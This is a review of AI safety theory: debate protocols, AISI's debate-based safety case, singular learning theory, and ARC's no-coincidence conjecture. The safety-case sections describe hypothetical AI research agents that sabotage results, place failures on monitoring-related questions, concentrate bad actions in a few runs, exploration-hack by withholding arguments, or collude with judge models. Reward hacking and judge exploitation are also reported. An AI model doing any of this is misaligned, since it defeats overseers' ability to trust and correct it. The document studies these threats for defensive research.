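Provers can make arguments more stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each point and taking a majority vote, but the pieces have to be independent. If 99 judgements are each wrong with probability 10%, independently, the majority is wrong less than once in 10²³ cases, but if one shared bias causes all the errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. It also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step, such as the initial interpretation of the question.

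### What the two theorems guarantee

The first guarantee, *completeness*, applies to honest provers. Suppose that for all but a fraction γ of questions, the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in its argument, and that for all but a fraction γ, the argument is ρ-stable. Then an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, however much computation the estimator has.

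The proof relies on stakes that grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4, an error of 0.4 about the main question requires an error of at least 0.1 about some subquestion, and the honest prover picks that subquestion. The error may shrink by a factor of four each round, but the stake quadruples, so the estimator can't gain by dividing a lie among many subclaims.

*Soundness*, the second guarantee, limits dishonest provers. For every prover strategy and every η > 0, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff below

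(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. A prover that is right 70% of the time therefore earns at most 0.7/ρ^(d+1) + η, and it could earn more by being honest if η is small enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the prover commits to a strategy first and both sides then play close to optimally, the prover answers all but a fraction of about 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε determines how small η and the departures from optimal play must be.

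The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a prover could still lie about a few of them. The order of the quantifiers also allows the estimator to depend on the prover's strategy, so an estimator that works against one prover may fail against another.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The theorems support her caution, because a prover who knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it still loses.

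### The size of the estimator

The corrected proof uses an estimator with

O(q · 2³q · n · d²/η²) gates,

where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q, and each gate may ask the prover a question. The branching factor q is the number of subclaims into which the prover divides each claim.

The exponential factor arises because q yes-or-no subclaims have 2^q possible combinations of answers. The proof builds the estimator by *gradient descent*, a method that repeatedly makes small corrections. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and looks for a test, based on the prover's behaviour, that can distinguish them from the truth. It adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test, then looks for another. The number of corrections is proportional to 2^q, and each correction adjusts all 2^q probabilities. The proof allows another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution. (The 2025 version, in which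 the estimator gave one conditional probability at a time, had 2 to the power 2q.)

The depth d has a larger effect through η than through its direct appearance as d². An honest prover's reward is about 1/ρ^(d+1), so η has to be a small fraction of that, such as ε/ρ^(d+1). Each extra level of debate therefore multiplies 1/η² by ρ².

The following numbers assume 1,000-bit questions, d = 5, ρ = 4, ε = 0.01 and a hidden constant of 1. This value of ρ fits a majority vote in which about two thirds of the subclaims are true.

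| | q = 10 | q = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of answers, 2^q | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 2 to the power 3q | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁶ |
| Gates in the estimator | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁵³ |
| End points of the full argument | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁸ |

If each gate took one question to the prover, and the prover answered a trillion questions a second, the estimator with q = 10 would need about 1.4 million years for one round. People could check all 100,000 end points in much less time. Making the argument deeper doesn't help when q = 10, because each added level multiplies the number of end points by 10 and the estimator's size by more than 16. When q = 40, the estimator becomes smaller than the full argument only at a depth of 126, where the argument has about 10²⁰² end points.

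A developer can't always choose a small q either. In the 2025 theorem, q was of order c·(8/ε)^c for a full argument of nᶜ steps. The prover could be wrong on up to a fraction 4ε of questions, so the guarantee was vacuous unless ε was below 1/4. With c = 2 and a hidden constant of 1, q would therefore have to be at least 2,048.

These are upper bounds, so a much smaller estimator may work. But the proof doesn't give a practical way to find any estimator. Each correction in the gradient descent requires the true answers, which in general take exponential time to compute. The finished circuit doesn't need them because the corrections are built in. The estimator therefore exists, but nobody knows how to write it, as with the short program that prints a collision in a hash function.

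Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that ordinary training will find a good estimator, and recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. They add that the prover's average payoff would show whether training had succeeded. However, a high payoff is good evidence of honesty only if the estimator is close to the best possible, because a prover facing a weak estimator might do as well by lying. Any argument that debate training makes a deployed model safe would have to rule this out.

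### Open problems and a cheaper protocol

AISI's list of open problems, as of December 2025, included several of these computational requirements. AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of the factors from depth, branching, stability and error, or prove that the bound is tight. It traces the factor 2^q to the old definition of stability. It also wants protocols that need less computation from the players, since the estimator currently needs more than the prover. AISI thinks the exponential-time step is probably unavoidable, but asks for a proof, or for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time method would be enough.

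In October 2026, Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the 2025 theorem published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which changes the protocol to avoid most of this computation. The prover now has to state an answer to every subquestion. Its opponent first checks whether the argument's ρ is within an agreed limit, and the prover loses if it isn't. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues from there.

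Suppose both sides accept a claim if most published papers on the subject support it. The prover says that two thirds of them do, but the claim is false. Then at least a sixth of all the papers are falsely cited as support, which is at least a quarter of the papers the prover cites. Checking one cited paper at random finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4, which is 1/ρ, so ρ is 4. If the prover cites only 50 of 99 papers, one false citation is enough to reverse the majority, so ρ is 50 and the prover loses if the agreed limit is 4.

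For other rules, the opponent solves a *linear program*, a standard optimization problem, to find how often to pick each subclaim. The opponent gives the subclaims weights that add up to ρ, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If the prover's conclusion is false, its false subclaims form such a set, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, without needing to know which subclaims are false. The program can have up to 2^q constraints, though for a majority vote the solution is to pick evenly among the supporting papers.

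In a debate with d levels, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates, each ending with one human judgement, are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the full argument would take 9.5 billion human judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 1,003 judgements if every step of an argument has a ρ of at least 4, all the final questions are different, and nothing is known about a human answer until someone asks for it.

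Both bounds have explicit constants, apply at a fixed size, and hold for each question, not just on average. The opponent's strategy is the same against every prover. But an honest prover must still find a stable argument and answer all of its subquestions correctly, and 4,700 human judgements is a lot for one training question.

Chen and colleagues use a single prover instead of two debaters, objecting that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. Classical single-prover proofs require a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can write one for human judgement. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement for *robust* computations, in which changing a share ε of the human answers never changes the result. If the prover is limited to polynomial time, the judge needs only O(1/ε) human answers, or about 100 for ε = 0.01 if the hidden constant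 is 1. Robustness is a strict kind of stability, and Li and colleagues show that it limits ρ to O(1/ε). The single-prover method also requires everyone to agree on the whole computation in advance, whereas a debater can construct an argument during the debate.

### Experiments with imperfect judges

If a protocol needs thousands of judgements per question, developers will probably use AI judges for most of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and AI judges. Each human participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. The result stated in the title is a problem for the theorems, which assume that the final answers are reliable.

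Debate training with weak AI judges can still help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker language model as the judge and didn't update it during training. Compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, debate reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. In another 2026 experiment, debate training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

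Earlier experiments suggest that the benefit of debate depends on what the judge can see. Short debates didn't make judges more accurate on questions about long texts when the judges lacked full access to the information. In a 2023 experiment, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer.

Even honest debaters can cause harm that the theorems don't address. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they can follow all the rules and still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

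## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case: from a theorem to a deployed model

The theorems about debate concern players who are close to optimal, but a developer must decide whether to use one particular trained model. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a plan for connecting the theorems to this decision. The plan relies on *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

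### Guarantees that hold with enough resources

AISI's alignment team builds its plan on *asymptotic guarantees*, proofs that a process with "enough resources" will meet some specification. The resources, which include training time, network capacity and the quality of human data, grow while the specification stays fixed. The proofs don't quantify "enough", and the amount may depend on the task and on how few errors the developer will accept. A developer can't tell from such a proof whether a particular training run has used enough, so AISI wants separate evidence that the run has converged.

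*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, by team member Pfau (2025), presents this approach as a middle ground between testing and full verification. Test sets can't cover every case in advance, and AISI thinks results from current models may not be strong enough evidence about later ones. Full verification would mean proving that one particular model obeys a specification on every input, for example that it never writes code with a backdoor, and AISI thinks this may be too hard. The compromise is to prove that a training game has only honest equilibria, then collect empirical evidence that training has reached one.

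*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" more loosely, for any argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. This looser definition is easier to apply because a developer can measure performance. But a model can perform well in training and still be far from the best possible play.

### The case for designing for the limit

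*The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should improve as developers use more computation on them. Debate is one example, since a longer debate should give a judge more reason for confidence. Another is Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", whose estimates of risk should converge to the correct ones as it computes for longer. On this view, theorists work out what a method converges to, and experimenters check whether real training meets the theorists' conditions.

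A method can converge to the wrong result. One commenter on the post mentions reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If developers train the language model against a fixed reward model for long enough, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers eventually falls, though a larger reward model reduces the gap. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, gave a similar example from Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained against one weak opponent soon learns bad habits that beat this opponent but lose badly to a strong one. A short training run might reveal neither problem, which is a good reason to study how a method behaves in the limit.

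The rate of improvement matters too. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation halves a method's error rate. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.001% then takes ten such increases, or ten billion times the computation, which makes the method impractical even though it improves with compute.

Irving defends theory by arguing that researchers need some way to study superintelligent systems before anyone builds them. AI companies mostly experiment on the most capable models they have. Researchers can also design small experiments around an obstacle they expect later, or write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and try to prove that a supervision method works in that model. Irving says nobody can currently prove this for any method in use. He distrusts experiments on current models partly because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of adversarial argument,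 whereas people can debate for hours.

The companies have decades of evidence that experiments work in machine learning, and some of their researchers expect good behaviour to generalise as models improve. Irving replies with an example from Google DeepMind, where a model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after some training on poetry. When his interviewer objects that models were much weaker then, Irving allows that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much. He accepts that the companies may be right and wants researchers to pursue both approaches.

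A mathematical model lets researchers reason about systems they can't test, but they also can't test whether the model resembles those systems. The approach is therefore more convincing when it uncovers a problem than when it proves success, because the proof depends on every assumption. Experiments can also uncover problems. Irving points out that experiments with human debaters revealed obfuscated arguments before anyone had a theoretical model of them.

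### An AI researcher in an offline datacentre

Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument that a developer might one day make about an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent is slightly better than people at this work, and the danger is that it sabotages research, for example by faking results.

The developer uses two copies of the system. One discusses ideas with staff but can't run code. The other runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends a fixed period such as 12 hours doing work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The developer trains the system through debate and continues this training during deployment, with a debate about every answer and action.

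Each paper must also pass n separate debates before anyone uses it. As with majority votes among judges, the repetition helps little if the debates all miss the same errors. They probably will, because they use the same model and the same kind of judge.

To show that the agent is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
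2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher level ε during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

| Claim | What mathematics can contribute | What other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached equilibrium | A proof that feasible models can play close to equilibrium | Signs that training has found such models and that they aren't holding back |
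| Equilibrium implies few mistakes | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full argument | Reasons to trust the full argument and its human judges |
| The error rate stays low | A bound on total losses under continued training | Checks that retraining is frequent and reaches every copy |
| Few mistakes can't do serious harm | A calculation of how many harmful actions to expect | Analysis of possible attacks and of the datacentre's security |

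The theorem about prover-estimator debate mainly supports the claim that equilibrium implies few mistakes, and it supports that claim only partly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, M, that would be impossible to run in practice: it writes out every argument and counterargument and submits every end point to a judge. The theorem links the outcome of a debate to the outcome of M, but no theorem shows that M's answers are true.

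M could go wrong in several ways. A debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that judges accept each part of a false argument. Some truths may be hard to argue for step by step, because researchers recognise them through experience. Human judges may also share biases. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a system can learn to exploit systematic ones. Since people can't judge every debate, the developer would use a model that simulates their verdicts, and that model might collude with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

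### How small the error tolerance has to be

Guarantees based on learning theory usually promise a success rate of 1 − ε. If ε is 10⁻⁶, a billion answers contain about 1,000 failures. A smaller ε can make even one failure unlikely. The probability of at least one failure in N answers is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual answers, which is Nε (the *union bound*). For a billion answers, an ε of 10⁻¹¹ keeps that probability at or below 1%.

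Establishing such a rate with 99% confidence would take about 460 billion random tests without a failure. A smaller tolerance also makes the debate theorem more demanding, because the theorem's upper bound on the size of the estimator grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. With ten subclaims per step, five levels and about 5% wrong answers, the bound was 4.5 × 10²⁵ gates. Reducing the share of wrong answers to 10⁻¹¹ raises the bound to about 10⁴⁵ gates.

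### Failures that a model can place

AISI warns that standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, whereas an advanced model might choose where to fail. Suppose that 1,000 of the billion answers are critical, perhaps because they concern the software that monitors the model. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and failures are random, the chance that at least one critical answer is wrong is about 0.1%. But a model that can recognise the critical questions could get all 1,000 wrong and every other answer right, with the same overall error rate.

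The union bound covers chosen failures too, as long as the questions in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the guarantee, but they may not. Suppose that some type of question makes up one in 10¹² training questions but one in 1,000 questions in deployment. A model that got all of these wrong could still have an error rate below 10⁻¹¹ in training, but it would fail about a million times in a billion answers in deployment.

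Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as the system can make it. They define Z as the number of bad actions the agent needs for effective sabotage, and argue that it can't take that many in one run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is 50. The expected number of bad actions is 10. If bad actions occur independently, the probability of 50 or more in a run is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

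If the agent can choose which runs to take bad actions in, a limit on their expected number gives much less protection. Over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 10,000 bad actions. An agent could behave perfectly in 800 runs and take 50 bad actions in each of the other 200, which would sabotage a fifth of its papers. Resetting the datacentre prevents bad actions in different runs from adding up, but it doesn't stop an agent from concentrating them in a few runs. To keep the share of sabotaged runs below 1% whatever the agent does, ε would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁵.

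A model might also do harm without making mistakes. Pfau worries about an assistant whose answers all look reasonable but which steers researchers away from one promising direction. AISI wants an "unexploitable search" method that makes a model choose randomly among good answers, so that it can't use the choice to pursue its own goals.

### Why single errors must be tolerable

The sketch is limited to *low-stakes* uses, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. Paul Christiano, who introduced the term in this sense, defined the stakes as low if L·k is small compared with the total value at stake, where L is the most damage that one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the developer retrains the system. If one bad action is enough for a catastrophe, retraining comes too late to prevent it.

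For low-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system:

O(L·k·√T + L·ε′·T).

The average loss per decision tends to at most a constant times L·ε′ as T grows. At a fixed T, however, the term with √T can be much larger than the error-rate term. With k = 1,000, T = 10⁹, ε′ = 10⁻⁶ and a hidden constant of 1, the error-rate term is 1,000·L, while the √T term is about 32 million·L. The √T term remains larger until T reaches 10¹⁸. With the same k and constant, the bound is vacuous for fewer than a million decisions because it exceeds the largest possible total loss.

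Actual losses could be much lower, but this bound alone doesn't establish that the error rate stays below ε throughout deployment. The developer would have to show that by measuring errors, which is difficult if people can't recognise them.

Buhl and colleagues have two early ideas for high-stakes uses, though they are far from confident in either. The system could propose many candidate actions and debate them before taking any, so that training corrects it before an error does harm. They also hope that tools for finding situations where a model would behave badly could produce better training data.

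### What training reaches

Training may not reach an equilibrium of the game. Buhl and colleagues divide this problem into three parts: showing that feasible models can play close to equilibrium, that training has converged, and that it has converged near a global equilibrium rather than a merely local one.

Rewards that level off are evidence that training has settled, but they also level off at a local equilibrium. For some games small enough to write out as a table, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in linear time. Debate is far too large to write out this way, and Buhl and colleagues call the linear-time result weak evidence that training can find an equilibrium in a realistic time.

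Their main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. An estimator might, for example, withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. If it used the counterargument in only one debate in 10¹², there would be about a 0.1% chance of it appearing in a billion training debates. The rewards would level off as if no better argument existed.

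The sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward. One proposal is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably wasn't exploration hacking. But the same system plays both roles, so the estimator may be exploration hacking too. Another proposal uses the best of many answers from a trusted model as a lower limit on the reward that more training should reach. A more capable system could exceed this limit and still hide its best strategies.

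Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to obtain robust guarantees, and call this a major gap. They still prefer working on this problem to trying to detect "scheming" directly, because reward is easier to define than a model's intentions. A guarantee of exploration helps only if the reward is accurate, because otherwise a model that explores more may find better ways to exploit its errors.

### Singular learning theory as a bridge

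Standard learning theory can prove that training comes close to the best possible result if the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, and AISI hopes that *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, will work better. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) explains that networks are singular because many settings of their weights produce the same function. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet gives the example of a ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Scaling its incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. He adds that such symmetries are only a first approximation to what the theory describes.

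The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it with data. After n examples, it favours regions of weights where

n·L + λ·log n

is small. Here L is the average loss on the examples, and λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model, it can be much smaller.

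*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the aim as relating training data to the structures inside a model. Researchers could then ask what change in the data would cause a given change in behaviour. If a small addition to the data would greatly increase the reward, the model may have been avoiding a strategy. Pfau suggests disturbing the weights to see whether performance that looks converged holds up, but said in 2025 that researchers were "pretty far from such results".

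In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the theory's approximation can be badly wrong with finite data. The theory fixes the number of parameters and lets the number of examples, n, grow. In the worst case, the approximation might need a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count, which is very large for real networks. For ten trillion examples, log n is only about 30, so a neglected term that doesn't grow with n but is 30 times as large as λ would be as large as λ·log n.

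The theory also requires the singularity to be exact. For example, suppose a network with three weights computes a·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). If the correct output is always 0, a small a is enough for a low loss, and λ is 1/2. If the correct output is 0.001·x₁, both a·b₁ and a·b₂ have to be right, and λ is 1. But if the data contain noise of about size 1, it takes around a million examples to tell the two cases apart. With 10,000 examples, a learner in the second case behaves much as it would in the first, even though λ is 1 in the limit.

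Vaintrob argues that the strengths of the different directions in a real network's weight matrices fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no clear gap between zero and nonzero. He reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate in a simplified model. He concedes that such worst-case arguments are weak by themselves, since approximations often work at much smaller sizes than theorems can guarantee. He also admires many of the field's experiments, including measurements of how a network responds to changes in its training data, and argues that these don't depend on the disputed approximation. AISI's proposed test for exploration hacking could therefore still work as an experimental tool if his objection is correct, but it would have no theorem behind it.

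Defenders of singular learning theory reply that it describes how the loss on a finite sample differs from the average loss, and that its effects appear at moderate sample sizes. They point out that physicists routinely use such approximations, and that only experiments can show where they are valid. Critics answer that the neglected terms can also be estimated mathematically, and some guess that large networks generalise long before those terms become small. In the discussion of *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a defender lists among the open questions whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate in practice and how Bayesian learning relates to stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step training method that developers use.

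A further difficulty is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies and so influences which examples it learns from. The standard theory assumes that the examples come from a fixed distribution.

### Changes since the sketch

The prover-estimator protocol was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, and they left the evidence for stability blank. The corrected theorem of July 2026 requires a stricter kind of stability than the 2025 version, so a developer has to show more. The sketch treats unstable questions as a loss of usefulness, not a danger, because the protocol should give no answer to them.

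The sketch also requires a proof that the estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover. The corrected theorem has a factor exponential in the number of subclaims per step, so it meets this requirement only if that number stays fixed or grows very slowly. The October 2026 protocol avoids most of this extra computation, but requires an honest prover to answer every subquestion.

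One commenter on AISI's plan didn't expect debate to work but thought many of its subproblems were worth solving anyway. They doubted that anyone could define "systematic human error" in advance, because every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. The reply was to assume only that people are wrong about some unknown fraction ε of questions, and to have the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could reverse the answer. The robust computations that Chen and colleagues studied in 2026 satisfy a similar condition.

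Irving, who co-wrote both the sketch and the debate protocol, has become more cautious about the part of the case that the theorem was meant to support. The 2025 sketch expressed optimism that the new protocol would avoid obfuscated arguments. In his 2026 interview, he said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution", and added that the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise themselves.

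## A conjecture about circuits, offered as a test of whether neural networks can be explained

AISI's safety case depends on measuring how well a model performs, but a model can perform well in training while hiding what it would do elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded and now runs, wants to predict a network's behaviour from its weights instead. This approach assumes that the behaviour has an explanation that a person or program could write down. In 2025 ARC published a mathematical conjecture meant to make that assumption precise enough to test.

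### Outrageous coincidences

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of pi, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to appear more often than another. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect to find a reason. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* holds that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

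Neyman (2025), in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A computational no-coincidence principle*, applies this idea to neural networks. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights does, which is a surprising property of a large mathematical object. If all such properties have explanations, this one does too. ARC wants to give the explanation, which people need not understand, to programs that estimate the probability of rare disasters or detect when a model has produced a good-looking answer for the wrong reason.

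Researchers disagree about ARC's intuition, which is hard to debate because it is so vague. Neyman writes that if the formal version is false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

### The conjecture

A circuit is *reversible* if every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits. ARC considers reversible circuits C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the n final zeros into ones.

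The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and an *advice string*, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of the circuit makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and applies one of the 40,320 possible permutations of the eight three-bit strings.

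The same verifier has to work at every size n, but the advice can differ from circuit to circuit, and nobody has to be able to find it. Advice that V accepts also doesn't have to prove P. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n, P holds with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. ARC expects V to accept all such circuits, even those without P, because their first n bits are unchanged. A similar verifier for neural networks could confirm that a model has a structure that might well produce good behaviour, even if the model behaves badly.

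### Small circuits

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit acts like a random permutation, each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, almost independently of the others. The probability that none does is therefore about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2²ⁿ, which is close to e^(−2ⁿ) for large n.

| n | Gates | Inputs to check | Probability of P by chance | Time to check every input at a billion gates per second |
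|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/16 | None to speak of |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2²⁰, about a million | e⁻¹⁰²⁴, about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | 1 second |
| 16 | 4,096 | 2³², about 4 billion | about 10⁻²⁸⁴⁶² | 5 hours |
| 40 | 64,000 | 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴ | e^(−2⁴⁰) | 2.5 trillion years |

The conjecture fails at n = 1 because the property is too likely to hold by chance. The figure of 1/16 treats the four outputs as independent, and for an exact random permutation of three-bit strings the probability is 1/70. That is still more than 1%, and V has to accept every circuit with the property, so V cannot meet the 99% condition. The conjecture evidently needs the words "for large enough n".

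At n = 10 the property is extremely rare, but a verifier can run the circuit on all million inputs and needs no advice. The coincidence isn't outrageous in ARC's sense either. When a critic objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, an ARC researcher replied that the number of candidates matters. A one-in-a-million event needs no reason if it had a billion chances. ARC's recipe yields about 10⁶⁴¹⁴ circuits at n = 10, so about 10⁵⁹⁶⁹ of them should have property P by accident. The expected number of such circuits first falls below one at n = 16.

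ARC's researchers report that small circuits with property P have obvious structure, but sampling would be unlikely to find those that have the property by accident. At n = 10, at least one random circuit in 10¹⁸⁵ has the property because its gates leave one of the last ten bits alone until a final gate flips it. These circuits outnumber the accidental ones by about 10²⁶⁰ to 1. The conjecture, however, requires advice for every circuit with the property, including the accidental ones.

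For any finite set of circuits, a lookup table satisfies the conjecture as long as the property is rare enough. V can contain a list of the circuits in the set that have property P, accept those circuits without needing advice, and reject the rest. As with the table of positions for ordinary chess, the size of the list doesn't matter in theory. So no discovery about one network, or about all the networks anyone will ever train, could refute the conjecture.

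### Versions that were too easy

ARC reached this statement after rejecting two simpler ones. The first concerned circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was always outputting 1. A verifier could check for this without any explanation of the circuit, by running it on seven inputs and accepting if every output was 1. Every circuit with the property would pass, while a random function would pass with probability 1/128, which is below 1%. Random circuits also don't behave like random functions. Under some of the most natural ways of drawing them, most deep circuits give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising.

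In the second version, circuits had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because it takes about 2ⁿ tries to find an all-zero output even in a random function. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits are better in this respect, since researchers conjecture that no efficient test can tell sufficiently deep ones from random permutations.

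ARC had also tried the idea on graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. It could prove a no-coincidence principle in that setting, but for an uninteresting reason.

Neyman says ARC would also revise the current version if someone found a clever verifier that made it trivial. The conjecture doesn't require the advice to describe the circuit's structure, and Neyman thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make it true than false. A proof might therefore do little to show that networks have explanations.

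### From 99% to 100%

If V never accepted a circuit that lacks property P, accepted advice would be a short proof that the circuit has the property. Checking for P is coNP-hard, so every problem in coNP would have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists, including ARC's, believe the two classes differ.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as deciding whether a circuit always answers no, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. Given any circuit D that answers yes or no, we can build a reversible circuit that carries an input x for D followed by n further bits. It leaves those n bits alone if D answers yes to x and flips them all if D answers no. Some input ending in n zeros therefore produces an output ending in n zeros exactly when some x makes D answer yes, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D always answers no. ARC's post has this last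 step the wrong way round.

Allowing V to wrongly accept 1% of random circuits makes its task much easier. Nearly all random circuits look random, so V can accept any circuit with an odd feature, such as too many gates of one type, without checking whether that feature leads to P. ARC chose the 99% figure for convenience and suspects that the share of wrongly accepted circuits could be exponentially small.

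One reader of the post proved that the percentage can be raised, given an extra assumption. Call a circuit a *false positive* if V accepts it with some advice although it lacks property P. The advice, together with an input that violates P, is a short proof that the circuit is a false positive. An efficient translation therefore turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive. A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). A circuit with P still passes, because f(C) then has P too. A false positive passes only if V also wrongly accepts f(C).

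The extra assumption is that each repetition of this step removes at least a fixed share δ of the remaining false positives. After m rounds, at most 0.01·(1 − δ)ᵐ of the circuits without P are false positives. The reader considers the assumption reasonable but not obvious, since the translation might preserve whatever caused V to wrongly accept the circuit the first time.

With δ = 1/2, fourteen rounds reduce the false-positive rate to less than one in a million. If each translation squares the circuit's size, the bound on the advice's length could grow from |C| to |C|¹⁶³⁸⁴, where |C| is the size of the original circuit.

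The reader is inclined to think that the conjecture is false. Disproving it would be very hard, because a disproof would also show that NP and coNP are different. ARC suspects that a proof is out of reach too, because the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. Neyman still thinks that someone could find a particular verifier that very likely works. Researchers are therefore more likely to learn from whether they find one than from a theorem.

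### Networks in place of circuits

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson first needed networks that behave like random functions, but in a deep network of ReLU units, the outputs for two different inputs become more alike with every layer. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets both conditions, as does ReLU minus 1/√(2π) (about 0.4).

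Their conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth of order log n. A network has the rare property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The conditions on the verifier and the advice stay the same. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

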